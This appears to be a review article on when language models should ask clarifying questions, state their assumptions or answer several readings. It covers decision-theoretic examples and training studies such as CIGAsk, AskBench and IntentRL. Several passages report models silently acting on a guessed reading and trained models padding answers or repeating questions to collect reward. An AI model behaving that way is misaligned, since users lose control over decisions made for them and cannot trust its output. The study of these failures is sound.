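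The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged whether finished answers were correct, half of them with this interface and half with the ordinary record of the agent's actions. Accuracy was 77.1% with the interface and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the interface and 271 without it.

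Their average confidence in answers they wrongly accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though with so few cases the true increase could be close to zero. One participant explained a decision by saying that the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but an assumption can make sense to a reader and still be wrong for the person who made the request.

This is the most direct test of the remedy, but it doesn't isolate the remedy's effect. The interface also showed green ticks beside completed requirements, which may have encouraged false confidence, and the researchers wrote its contents by hand. More importantly, the participants were judging somebody else's questions, so they had no intention of their own to compare the assumptions with. A person who wants cheap thrillers and any horror film would know at once that the assumption "both genres" is wrong. Several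 participants said that the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work than in the study, and three disagreed with some and would have changed them.

After a user notices a wrong assumption, the model still has to undo it. Wu's tool regenerates only the code that depends on the revised assumption. This changed less of the program than the alternatives did, but the tool had trouble when one change required others elsewhere. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that a correction late in a conversation may work less well than a clear request at the start, although they didn't test corrections to stated assumptions. They advise users to put all the requirements into a single instruction and start a new conversation. For the film request, that means asking again for "all horror films, plus thrillers with a 20M budget".

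## When a clarifying question is worth asking

Asking a question before starting work keeps the model from acting on a wrong assumption, but it takes up every user's time, including that of the 70% whose film request the model would have read correctly. The standard rule in decision theory is to ask when the expected gain from knowing the answer, called the **value of information**, outweighs the burden of asking.

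### The rule applied to the film request

Suppose the right list is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. A model that can't ask does best by choosing sense A, which is worth 0.7 on average. A model that asks and gets a clear reply always delivers the right list, but having to answer the question makes the result worth less to the user. Asking is therefore better if it reduces that worth by less than 0.3.

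The limit rises when mistakes do damage. If the model acts on the list instead of just showing it, and acting on the wrong reading harms the user by 2, choosing sense A is worth only 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. A question is then worth asking if its burden on the user is no more than 0.9, although the probabilities haven't changed.

For any number of readings, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the user meant reading *i*, and U(*a*, *i*) the value of action *a* to a user who did. Then:

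value of asking = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ maxₐ U(*a*, *i*) − maxₐ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ U(*a*, *i*)

In the first term the model picks the best action after learning which reading the user meant, and in the second it has to pick one action for all users. If the same action is best under every reading, the difference is zero, and the question isn't worth asking however uncertain the model is. The formula also assumes that the user's reply reveals the intended reading. If a third of users answer "whatever you think", the value of asking about the film request falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

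One misreading often does more harm than the other. Suppose the user wants to *keep* horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget and delete everything else, with no backup. Acting in sense A would destroy most of the horror films of a user who meant sense B. Acting in sense B would keep too many films, but a user who meant sense A could delete the rest later. If a correct guess is worth 1, the first mistake −2 and the second 0, then acting in sense A has an expected value of 0.1 and acting in sense B has one of 0.3. Sense B is now the better guess, even though only 30% of users mean it, and a question is worth up to 0.7.

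A model can also state its assumption or answer both readings. The table compares the options using invented penalties of 0.1 for reading past a second list and 0.2 for answering a question or making a correction. As in the earlier example, half of the users whose request the model misreads notice the assumption when the model states it.

| Response | Showing a list (wrong list worth 0) | Irreversible action (wrong one costs 2) |
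|---|---|---|
| Choose sense A silently | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Choose sense A and say so afterwards | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Cover both readings | 0.90 | not possible |
| Ask first | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Covering both readings beats a silent choice when the penalty for the extra reading is below 0.3, and it beats asking when that penalty is smaller than the penalty for a question. This advantage disappears as the number of readings grows. With five readings and a penalty of 0.1 for each of the four unwanted lists, covering them all carries a total penalty of 0.4, and asking is better. Stating the assumption does slightly better than asking in the first column because a question adds a penalty for every user, while a correction adds one only for users who spot a misreading.

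### Stakes, patience and the choice of question

A small chance of a large loss can justify a question even when the model is nearly certain. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's current guidance in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Suppose a correct payment is worth 1, a payment to a fraudster is worth −50, and the chance of fraud is 1%. Paying without asking is worth 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 on average. Checking first can raise this to 0.99 by preventing the fraudulent payment, so the check is worth up to 0.5. That is more than a question is worth in the film request, even though the agent is 99% sure.

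How much time a question takes from the user depends on when it arrives. Someone waiting at the keyboard loses a few seconds, but someone who leaves an agent running over lunch may come back to find that it stopped after a minute. The number of questions also matters, because with a penalty of 0.2 per question, asking about all 3.8 assumptions in Wu's average programming task would cancel about three quarters of the value of a perfect answer.

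*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system for choosing questions when a model can ask only a few. CAPE first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then chooses questions by information gain, which is how much it expects the reply to reduce its uncertainty about the user. After each reply, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of all the other preferences, including those it never asks about. With five questions per simulated user, the final answers matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model that learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning.

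However, information gain doesn't account for the stakes. If users of the film database split 50/50 over sorting by title or by year, a question about sorting yields 1 bit of information, while one about the budget yields only 0.88. But the budget question is more worth asking, because a list in the wrong order is only a minor nuisance.

Asking a clarifying question can make a model's answer worse, even though in theory the value of information is never negative, because the model can always ignore the reply. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic response.

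### Estimating the probability of each reading

The rule depends on how often users mean each reading, which a model can't observe directly. The simplest way to estimate this is to sample several answers and count how many follow each reading. This fails when all the samples agree, as in Richter and Papadakis's simulation, because the estimated value of asking is then zero. Disagreement among samples can also mislead, because a model that hasn't learned the relevant fact may guess differently each time, even if the question is clear.

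A program can also use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words to decide when to ask. Bila and colleagues report that in earlier studies these probabilities poorly matched people's decisions to ask for clarification, except when the model chose from a short list of options. One reason may be that a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same reading as well as among different readings.

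Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. When Bila and colleagues piloted their block-building game, Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 reported full confidence throughout, even on vague instructions.

Asking for the whole distribution may work better. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiment, it roughly halved the error, but the remaining error of 0.22 could still change the decision about whether to ask a question. If a model put sense A at 0.92 instead of 0.7, the estimated value of a question would be 0.08 instead of 0.3. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the model wouldn't ask.

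Probes of internal states, like those Cheng and colleagues used to find assumptions about users, might detect an ambiguity that never shows up in the model's answers. But someone has to label the training examples as ambiguous or clear, so the probe's results depend on that person's judgement of which second readings are reasonable. A high ambiguity score also doesn't distinguish a 50/50 split between readings among users from a 95/5 split. Developers of a widely used product could better estimate the split from their own records, by counting how often users correct each reading.

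### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models ask about the ambiguities they can recognise. They took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models responded to every question, and GPT-5-nano labelled each response according to whether it contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an actual answer. In a separate test, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

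The models called between 15% and 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but asked about only 0.2% to 4.9% of them. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
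| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The gap is real, but the first column overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them best, with a difference of 24 points. The prompt probably contributed to the overstatement, because it listed many kinds of ambiguity and asked the model to look for them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

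The labels are also slightly inconsistent. GPT-5-nano labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a question and none as containing a refusal, yet it labeled only 91.7% as containing nothing but an answer. Even if all the remaining responses had included a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked for clarification on only about 8% of the ambiguous questions.

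Under the rule, a model doesn't always need to ask. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, and AmbigQA lists an average of 4.3 readings per ambiguous question, some of which few people would have in mind. The study also can't show how often models chose a reading without saying so, because a response that stated its assumption or answered every reading would still count as just an answer. Su and Cardie also asked the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions.

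When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. They attribute the models' general tendency not to ask to training that rewards direct answers, but they didn't compare models before and after post-training.

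These models are old, but Bila and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.1. In the second version of their game, models earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns 20*p* − 10 points on average. Asking earns 5, assuming the model then builds correctly, so asking is better when *p* is below 0.75. The best strategy was therefore to never ask the cooperative speaker about a vague instruction, and to always ask the careless one once the pattern was clear.

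None of the three models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions, although in the first version of the game it had lowered its stated confidence with the careless speaker more than the other models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked the cooperative speaker 8.5 and the careless one 9.5. In a pilot where questions were free, models asked about nearly every vague instruction. They seem to have responded to the price of a question but hardly at all to how much they needed the answer. Bila and colleagues note that the fixed price is artificial, since the downside of asking varies in real conversations.

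People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines dialogues in which one person instructs another who is building something. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on a guess. One builder didn't ask what "the same thing" referred to and then discovered how much work it involved. Guessing is more reasonable in that setting than in a long agent task, because the person giving instructions can see a mistake as soon as it happens.

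### What developers ask of their models

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an earlier version of the spec. Guidelines are the weakest kind of default. The October 2026 version adds a section on using context such as memories and past conversations. According to KIberblick's summary, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would be costly. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.

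The new Spec also limits how far the model may infer the user's intent. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that silently chooses sense A because most people mean it comes close to what OpenAI warns against, at least for the 30% who mean something else.

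Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, taking their instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Stopping for human input during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible and keep working. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This follows the logic of the value of information, since asking is less worthwhile when a wrong choice can be reversed or the answer would take a long time to arrive.

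Neither company sets a numerical threshold, and any single number would be wrong for most tasks. Examples could fill the gap, but Mowshowitz complains that many of those in the new Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The changed bank details are arguably one of these easy examples. The film request would be a harder test, because whether to ask or show both lists depends on how much a second list bothers the user. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

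## Training a model to ask

Models rarely ask for clarification, even when they can recognise a request as ambiguous, and one likely reason is how developers collect preferences. An annotator usually compares two replies to the same message without seeing any later turns. A reply that guesses what the film request means gives the annotator a list of films, while a reply that asks a question offers nothing to use until the user has answered and the model has replied again.

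Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. Standard preference training maximizes a policy's average U(θ, *q*, *a*), where θ is what the user wants, *q* is their message and *a* is a single reply. The user cares about the value of the whole conversation, including replies that the model could write only after learning more. The two objectives agree if the first reply ends the conversation, but they can differ if it is a question. The explanation remains a conjecture, because Herlihy and colleagues did not compare a model trained on ratings of single replies with one trained on ratings of whole conversations.

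They did show that answering too soon can lead to worse recommendations. GPT-4 recommended films to simulated users who had up to four requirements and sometimes mentioned only one or none. It mostly answered these vague requests directly. Asking a question first received no credit on the first turn, but the recommendations on the second turn met more of the user's requirements than a direct answer did. The direct answers were also the longest replies on average, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra titles.

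Even if annotators saw the rest of the conversation, most would still vote against asking. Suppose again that the right list of films is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and that having to answer a question takes 0.2 off the result. For the 70% of annotators who read the request in sense A, an immediate answer in that sense is worth 1 and a conversation with a question is worth 0.8. They would vote for the immediate answer, and a reward model trained on the votes would rank the question lower. Yet across all annotators, asking has an average value of 0.8, against 0.7 for the immediate answer. To favour asking, training has to average the outcomes instead of counting votes.

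### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a response by its outcomes in later turns, averaged across users. For each factual question in their data, they treat each different answer that annotators gave as the one a separate simulated user wants. The model proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each user replies to each clarifying question, and the model then answers. A proposal's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. With one user for each sense of the film request, a good question scores 2 out of 2 and a direct answer 1 out of 2. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. They then use DPO to train the model on pairs of proposals with different scores.

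The researchers also ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They measured F1, here the overlap between the answers users got and the answers they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Llama 3 8B, F1 rose from 31.5 to 36.5 with the new scores and fell slightly, to 30.9, with the reward model. Across three base models, the new scores beat the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Single-turn ratings are evidently poor at picking out a useful question. But every candidate was a question, so the comparison doesn't show whether such ratings favour answers over questions.

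Some of the gain may also come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users had seen the correct answer, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained it word for word, a reply can point to an answer without stating it. On questions with only one correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify, Llama 3's F1 was 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first.

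Learning *when* to ask proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could ask or answer agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a program that asked equally often but at random. It did somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly. I think the difficulty is partly due to the scoring, because it assigns one user to each reading.

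A request that 95% of people mean the same way therefore looks like an even split, and asking about it seems far more valuable than it is.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations and to replies of any kind. The reward for a reply is the average, over simulated continuations of the conversation, of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + a judge's score for interactivity

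where tokens are the pieces of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the price of each. A question adds to the length, so it has to earn its place by improving the result or the judge's score. Simulating every conversation to its end would be expensive, so the method looks only a few turns ahead, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model solved 13.0% of programming tasks, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. The reported average improvement of 18.5% is relative, and the absolute gains are only a few points. Interactivity was 46.3% higher, but the training had directly rewarded interactivity as scored by a language model.

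### Fixed rewards for missing details

A single score at the end of a conversation reveals little about which question helped. Newer methods therefore also reward individual questions. For AskBench, a benchmark and training method, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, start from complete exam questions. A language model removes details from each one and keeps a checklist of what it removed. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain." During training, a larger model plays the user, reveals only what the trained model asks for, and helps set the reward for each turn:

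| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.5% of the incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2%. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56.7% accuracy although it had all the details in only 12.4% of cases, so a strong model can often get the right answer without all of them.

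Asking probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The trained model's accuracy on complete medical exam questions, where it had nothing to ask, also rose from 65.3% to 93.6%.

Every training prompt had something wrong with it, so the model got no practice at recognising requests that need no question. Zhao and colleagues tested it on IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks. The original model had answered every clear task directly, but the trained model answered only 62.5% of them directly. The published rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were eight clear tasks and that the trained model asked a needless question on three of them.

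The reward formula also doesn't check whether the user has already given a detail, so the model can earn another 0.8 by asking for it again. A second version of the model, trained to correct false claims in the prompt, asked at least one redundant question in 46.3% of conversations about such claims. Zhao and colleagues set the reward values by hand and did not test how much the results depend on them.

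### Rewarding the information in the reply

CIGAsk needs no checklist. The method, from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses only the correct answer to each training question and a label that marks the question as ambiguous or clear. After the user replies to a clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer *y*\* twice, once with the user's reply *u* in the conversation and once with it removed:

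gain = log P_frozen(*y*\* | conversation with *u*) − log P_frozen(*y*\* | conversation without *u*)

The gain is a log-likelihood ratio, and it is positive if the reply made the correct answer more probable. Suppose the frozen model initially gives the query for sense A a probability of 0.7 and the query for sense B 0.3, and the reply raises the probability of the query the user wants to 0.9. The gain is ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25, if the user means sense A, and ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10, if the user means sense B. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3.

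A vague clarifying question helps little. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct figure.

The scorer is frozen so that the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. A model that scored its own questions could raise the ratio by getting worse at answering without the reply. When the current model did the scoring instead, F1 fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and the share of ambiguous queries it asked about fell from 87.3% to 23.3%.

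The gain applies only to questions the model actually asks, so a second reward covers the decision to ask. The model receives +0.30 for asking about an ambiguous query and −0.30 for failing to. On a clear query, it receives −0.30 for asking and nothing for answering directly. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, separate the effects of the two rewards:

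| Training | Asked: ambiguous queries | Asked: clear queries | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% | 58.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |
| With the information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| With the bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

The bonus increases asking the most, and adding the information gain further improves the model's answers. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

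The 26% matters because only about 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At these rates, roughly three in five of the model's questions concern clear queries. The information-gain reward may contribute to this, since a reply can make the correct answer more probable even if the query was already clear. The model asked fewer needless questions without that reward. On two sets of general trivia questions outside the training data, the model asked for clarification in only 5.6% and 9.4% of cases.

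### Making the price of a question an input

AskBench and CIGAsk build one trade-off between asking and answering into the model. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the trade-off in the prompt instead:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

The model sees α and β before it responds, so the same model can question a patient user and guess for someone who is driving. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. A question about the film request raises expected accuracy from 70 to 100, so by the value-of-information rule it is worth asking if α is below 30.

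To generate training data, Gemma 2 9B holds many conversations with a copy of itself that plays the user, under nine combinations of two penalties. The model can answer one reading or several, with or without asking a question first. For each query and pair of penalties, the researchers find which of these four strategies scored highest on average, then fine-tune the model on the best conversations that used it. They compare averages because a single conversation can score well through a lucky guess.

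Even with the penalties stated in the prompt, the untrained model asked *more* often on AmbigQA as the penalty for asking rose. Prompting it to reason first only made it insensitive to that penalty. After training, it asked less often as α rose and covered several readings less often as β rose, including at penalty values it had not seen in training.

On ambiguous queries from PACIFIC, the trained model earned an average reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for the untrained model when it always asked and 42.4 when it never asked. Choosing the best course for each query in hindsight would have earned 65.2. Better answers account for part of the gain, since accuracy on clear queries rose too.

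The gain on AmbigQA was smaller, from 1.3 when the model always answered directly to 6.6. Asking which reading the user meant helps little if the model doesn't know the answer to either, and on AmbigQA it had to answer from memory. Asking first raised the untrained model's accuracy on ambiguous queries by only 2 points there, compared with 10 on PACIFIC, where it had the document.

Someone still has to supply the penalties, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' behaviour to later work. They also treat all readings of a query as equally likely during training. For the film request, that assumption would raise the value of a question from 30 points to 50.

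### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

When the right move at each step is known, a model can learn to copy it. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compares such copying with reinforcement learning on shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" when there are many jackets in the room. The model sees a list of the items the customer could mean and can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand or position. It gains 1 point for naming the right item, and loses 1 for naming a wrong one and 0.1 for each question.

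Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and didn't ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. Most of its questions offered to add an item to the cart or help in some other way, rather than trying to clarify anything. Its prompt didn't include the goal of identifying an item, so these figures reflect its default behaviour. Its average reward was 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have received by never asking.

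Supervised training copied an oracle, a program that knows the right item and always asks about the attribute that best narrows the list. The resulting model asked in every ambiguous case and no clear one, and its average reward was 0.938. Three reinforcement learning methods then started from this model. ArCHer trains a separate critic to judge each turn, and BACE, the researchers' own method, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small component to choose between its proposed question and its proposed answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each method asked the right number of questions and then named the right item:

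| Method | Two questions needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% |

In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training cases. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. The reward still favored asking, since with two items left, a guess earns 0 on average, while a question that settles which one is meant earns 0.9.

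A more likely cause is that GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so it reinforces or discourages a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation equally. Only about 9% of the training cases needed more than one question, which left few examples to correct the error.

BACE's average reward was 0.940, almost the same as supervised training's. More than 99% of its decisions followed one rule: ask while more than one item is left. A programmer could have written that rule by hand, given the list of items. In the clear cases the list contained only one item, so the trained models could tell from the list whether to ask. Users who send the film request don't attach a list of its readings. In the CIGAsk experiments, where the model had to find the ambiguity itself, supervised training on about 1,300 example conversations produced a model that never asked.

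Contrasting examples may work better than imitation in such cases. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ambiguous booking requests, with one reward for using the required format and another based on a language model's rating of its questions. The share of tasks it completed rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

Supervised training reached only 28.8%. DPO reached 45.7%, with a margin of about 3 points, after training on pairs of conversations in which asking led to success and not asking led to failure. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that reinforcement learning added any benefit beyond training on the contrast between asking and not asking.

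All the models trained in these studies have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Larger models may need less training to learn when to ask.

### Needless questions and fixed lists

SpeakRL has no penalty for needless questions. Its format reward gives a full score only if the output contains a marked question, so a model can earn that score by asking every time. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage long or repetitive questioning. The shorter conversations in their test suggest that it didn't happen there, but the test dialogues came from the same source as the training data.

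A policy can also ask a sensible number of questions but fail to adapt them to the user. In the cold-start personalisation study by Bose and colleagues, the model trained with reinforcement learning settled on one fixed list of questions for everyone. Such a list is easy to learn because it gets a fair reward with the average user, whereas a follow-up tailored to one person's reply increases the reward only if the model also learns to use the next answer. This resembles the concentration on a single reading, except that the model has narrowed its questions instead of its answers. Bose and colleagues' own system avoided the problem because it chooses each question based on the replies so far.

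### Simulated users and real ones

These training methods simulate users with programs that are given the user's intent, or even the correct answer, and reply helpfully. Real people may not be able to answer the same questions. AskBench's checklist for the patient with chest pain includes the pattern on the heart trace, and its checklist for a child with a swollen abdomen includes whether there is a "positive fluid wave", a sign that a doctor checks for by hand. The simulated user can supply both, but a real patient or parent probably can't. Training on such replies doesn't teach a model which questions people can answer, or what to do when they reply "I don't know".

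A question is also less worth asking if the person has no settled preference or might give up on the conversation. Herlihy and colleagues cite older studies in which people did engage with clarifying questions from search engines and earlier conversational systems, and they call for similar studies with chatbots based on language models. Li and colleagues leave open how well their method would work with noisy or human replies.

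Wu and colleagues tested their model, CollabLLM, with 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers wrote documents with the help of an anonymous assistant, which was either CollabLLM or a model without its training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and the workers spent 10.4% less time, so the extra interaction seems to have saved more time than it took.

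However, CollabLLM also offered suggestions about the writing, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of its questions. People also expect some discussion when writing a document, and these people were being paid to finish it, so they may have been more patient than someone who wants a list of films.

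## Answering several readings at once

A model can avoid asking a clarifying question by answering each plausible reading and labelling the answers. For the film request, it would run both queries and put a label above each list showing which films the budget applies to.

Sampling the model repeatedly is a poor way to collect these answers. Saparina and Lapata, who devised the film request, gave Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, 131 ambiguous database questions without mentioning ambiguity. The model did not produce all the valid queries for any question, even with ten attempts at each. The sampling settings excluded less probable words, so some readings may have had a small probability but never appeared in the output. Saparina and Lapata therefore trained the model to list the readings in a single response.

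### How IntentRL scores a list of answers

In the **IntentRL** method, the model first reasons about how someone could understand the request, then writes up to five interpretations, each with an answer. A program compares the answers, but not the interpretations, with the known valid answers. It matches them one-to-one in whichever way gives the highest total similarity, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. Two SQL queries have a similarity of 1 if they return the same result and 0 otherwise. For text, similarity is word overlap.

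recall = total similarity of the matched answers / number of valid answers

precision = total similarity of the matched answers / number of answers given

The reward is recall if the training data contains several valid answers to the question, and precision if it contains only one.

Suppose the model answers the film request with sense A, sense B and a third query for films that are both horror films and thrillers. Two of the three answers are right, so recall is 2/2 = 1 and precision is 2/3. Because the request is ambiguous, the reward is 1, the same as without the third query. Two more wrong queries wouldn't lower it either. With text answers, an extra guess may even raise the reward, since it might share a few more words with a valid answer.

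Extra answers lower the score only on clear questions. A model that gives three answers to a clear question, one of them right, scores 0.33. But the prompt does not indicate whether the question is clear. Suppose the model is sure of one answer, and a second has probability *q* of also being valid. Giving only the first scores 1 − *q*/2 on average and giving both scores (1 + *q*)/2, so including the second raises the average score when *q* exceeds one half.

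The mix of training examples changes what that threshold means. Clear questions outnumber ambiguous ones by more than two to one in the original SQL data and by almost eight to one in the original conversational data, but Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous examples until they make up three quarters of the training set. A question with an even chance of being ambiguous in this mix would have only about a 13% chance in the original SQL data and about a 4% chance in the original conversational data. The training therefore rewards the model for adding second readings that are probably wrong.

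Without the repetition, the share of ambiguous SQL questions with every reading covered fell from 74.1% to 9.2%, while precision on clear conversational questions rose from 40.7% to 82.1%. Saparina and Lapata attribute the loss of coverage to the greater difficulty of ambiguous examples. That is probably part of the cause, but the shifted threshold would also reduce coverage.

### Results on databases and conversations

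The training examples and the main SQL test both come from Ambrosia, a dataset of questions about synthetic databases. AmbiQT has real-world databases that the model never saw in training. "Prompted" models received instructions to look for ambiguity and list the interpretations, but no additional training.

| Model | Ambrosia: every reading covered | Ambrosia: precision on clear questions | AmbiQT: every reading covered |
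|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 3.8% | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 18.3% | 57.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, prompted | 16.0% | 53.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised training | 58.8% | 74.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 74.1% | 74.7% | 49.1% |

On Ambrosia, IntentRL leads supervised training by 20 of the 131 ambiguous questions. The difference is more striking on AmbiQT, where supervised training left the model no better than before. This suggests that the model had mostly learned patterns specific to Ambrosia. IntentRL's gain carried over to the new databases, although a much larger model reached 38.2% on them with prompting alone.

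GPT-5.4 scored low mainly because it missed readings, not because it wrote bad SQL. It found the right query for 82.2% of clear questions. If it wrote the query for each of two readings equally well, it would get both right about two thirds of the time, far above its score of 16%.

The conversational test consists of questions about a passage, such as "What other state ruled it?" after an exchange about Bohemia and Silesia. IntentRL covered every reading of 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 20.3% for supervised training. On clear questions, its precision was 40.7%, the same as the prompted model's before training and well below the 70.6% from supervised training. The right answer was nearly always in the list, but about three in five of the listed answers didn't match it.

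Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many interpretations is better than silently committing to a wrong one. This argument is fair for a question about a drug dose but weaker for one about who ruled Silesia, especially since 88% of the questions in this test set are clear and most users would be reading extra answers they don't need.

### Labels that repeat the ambiguity

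Even when a list covers every reading, the user may not be able to tell the answers apart. Saparina and Lapata print the trained model's whole response to a version of the film request. Of the five queries in the response, two apply the budget to both genres, two apply it only to thrillers, and one can't return anything because it requires a single genre entry to be horror and thriller at once.

Both valid readings are present, so recall is 1, but no label describes the reading in which the budget applies only to thrillers. One query with that reading is labelled as showing films that are "either horror or thriller and have a budget of 20 million", which describes the other reading. A user who can't read SQL would have no way to pick the right list. A program could remove the duplicates by comparing the query results, but this wouldn't correct the labels.

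The reward doesn't depend on the labels, so training doesn't directly push the model to make them informative. Human annotators judged 172 of the model's interpretation–answer pairs and found about nine in ten interpretations compatible with their answers. But a label as vague as the original request is compatible with either answer, so this test doesn't measure whether the labels help a user choose between answers.

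### Listing compared with asking

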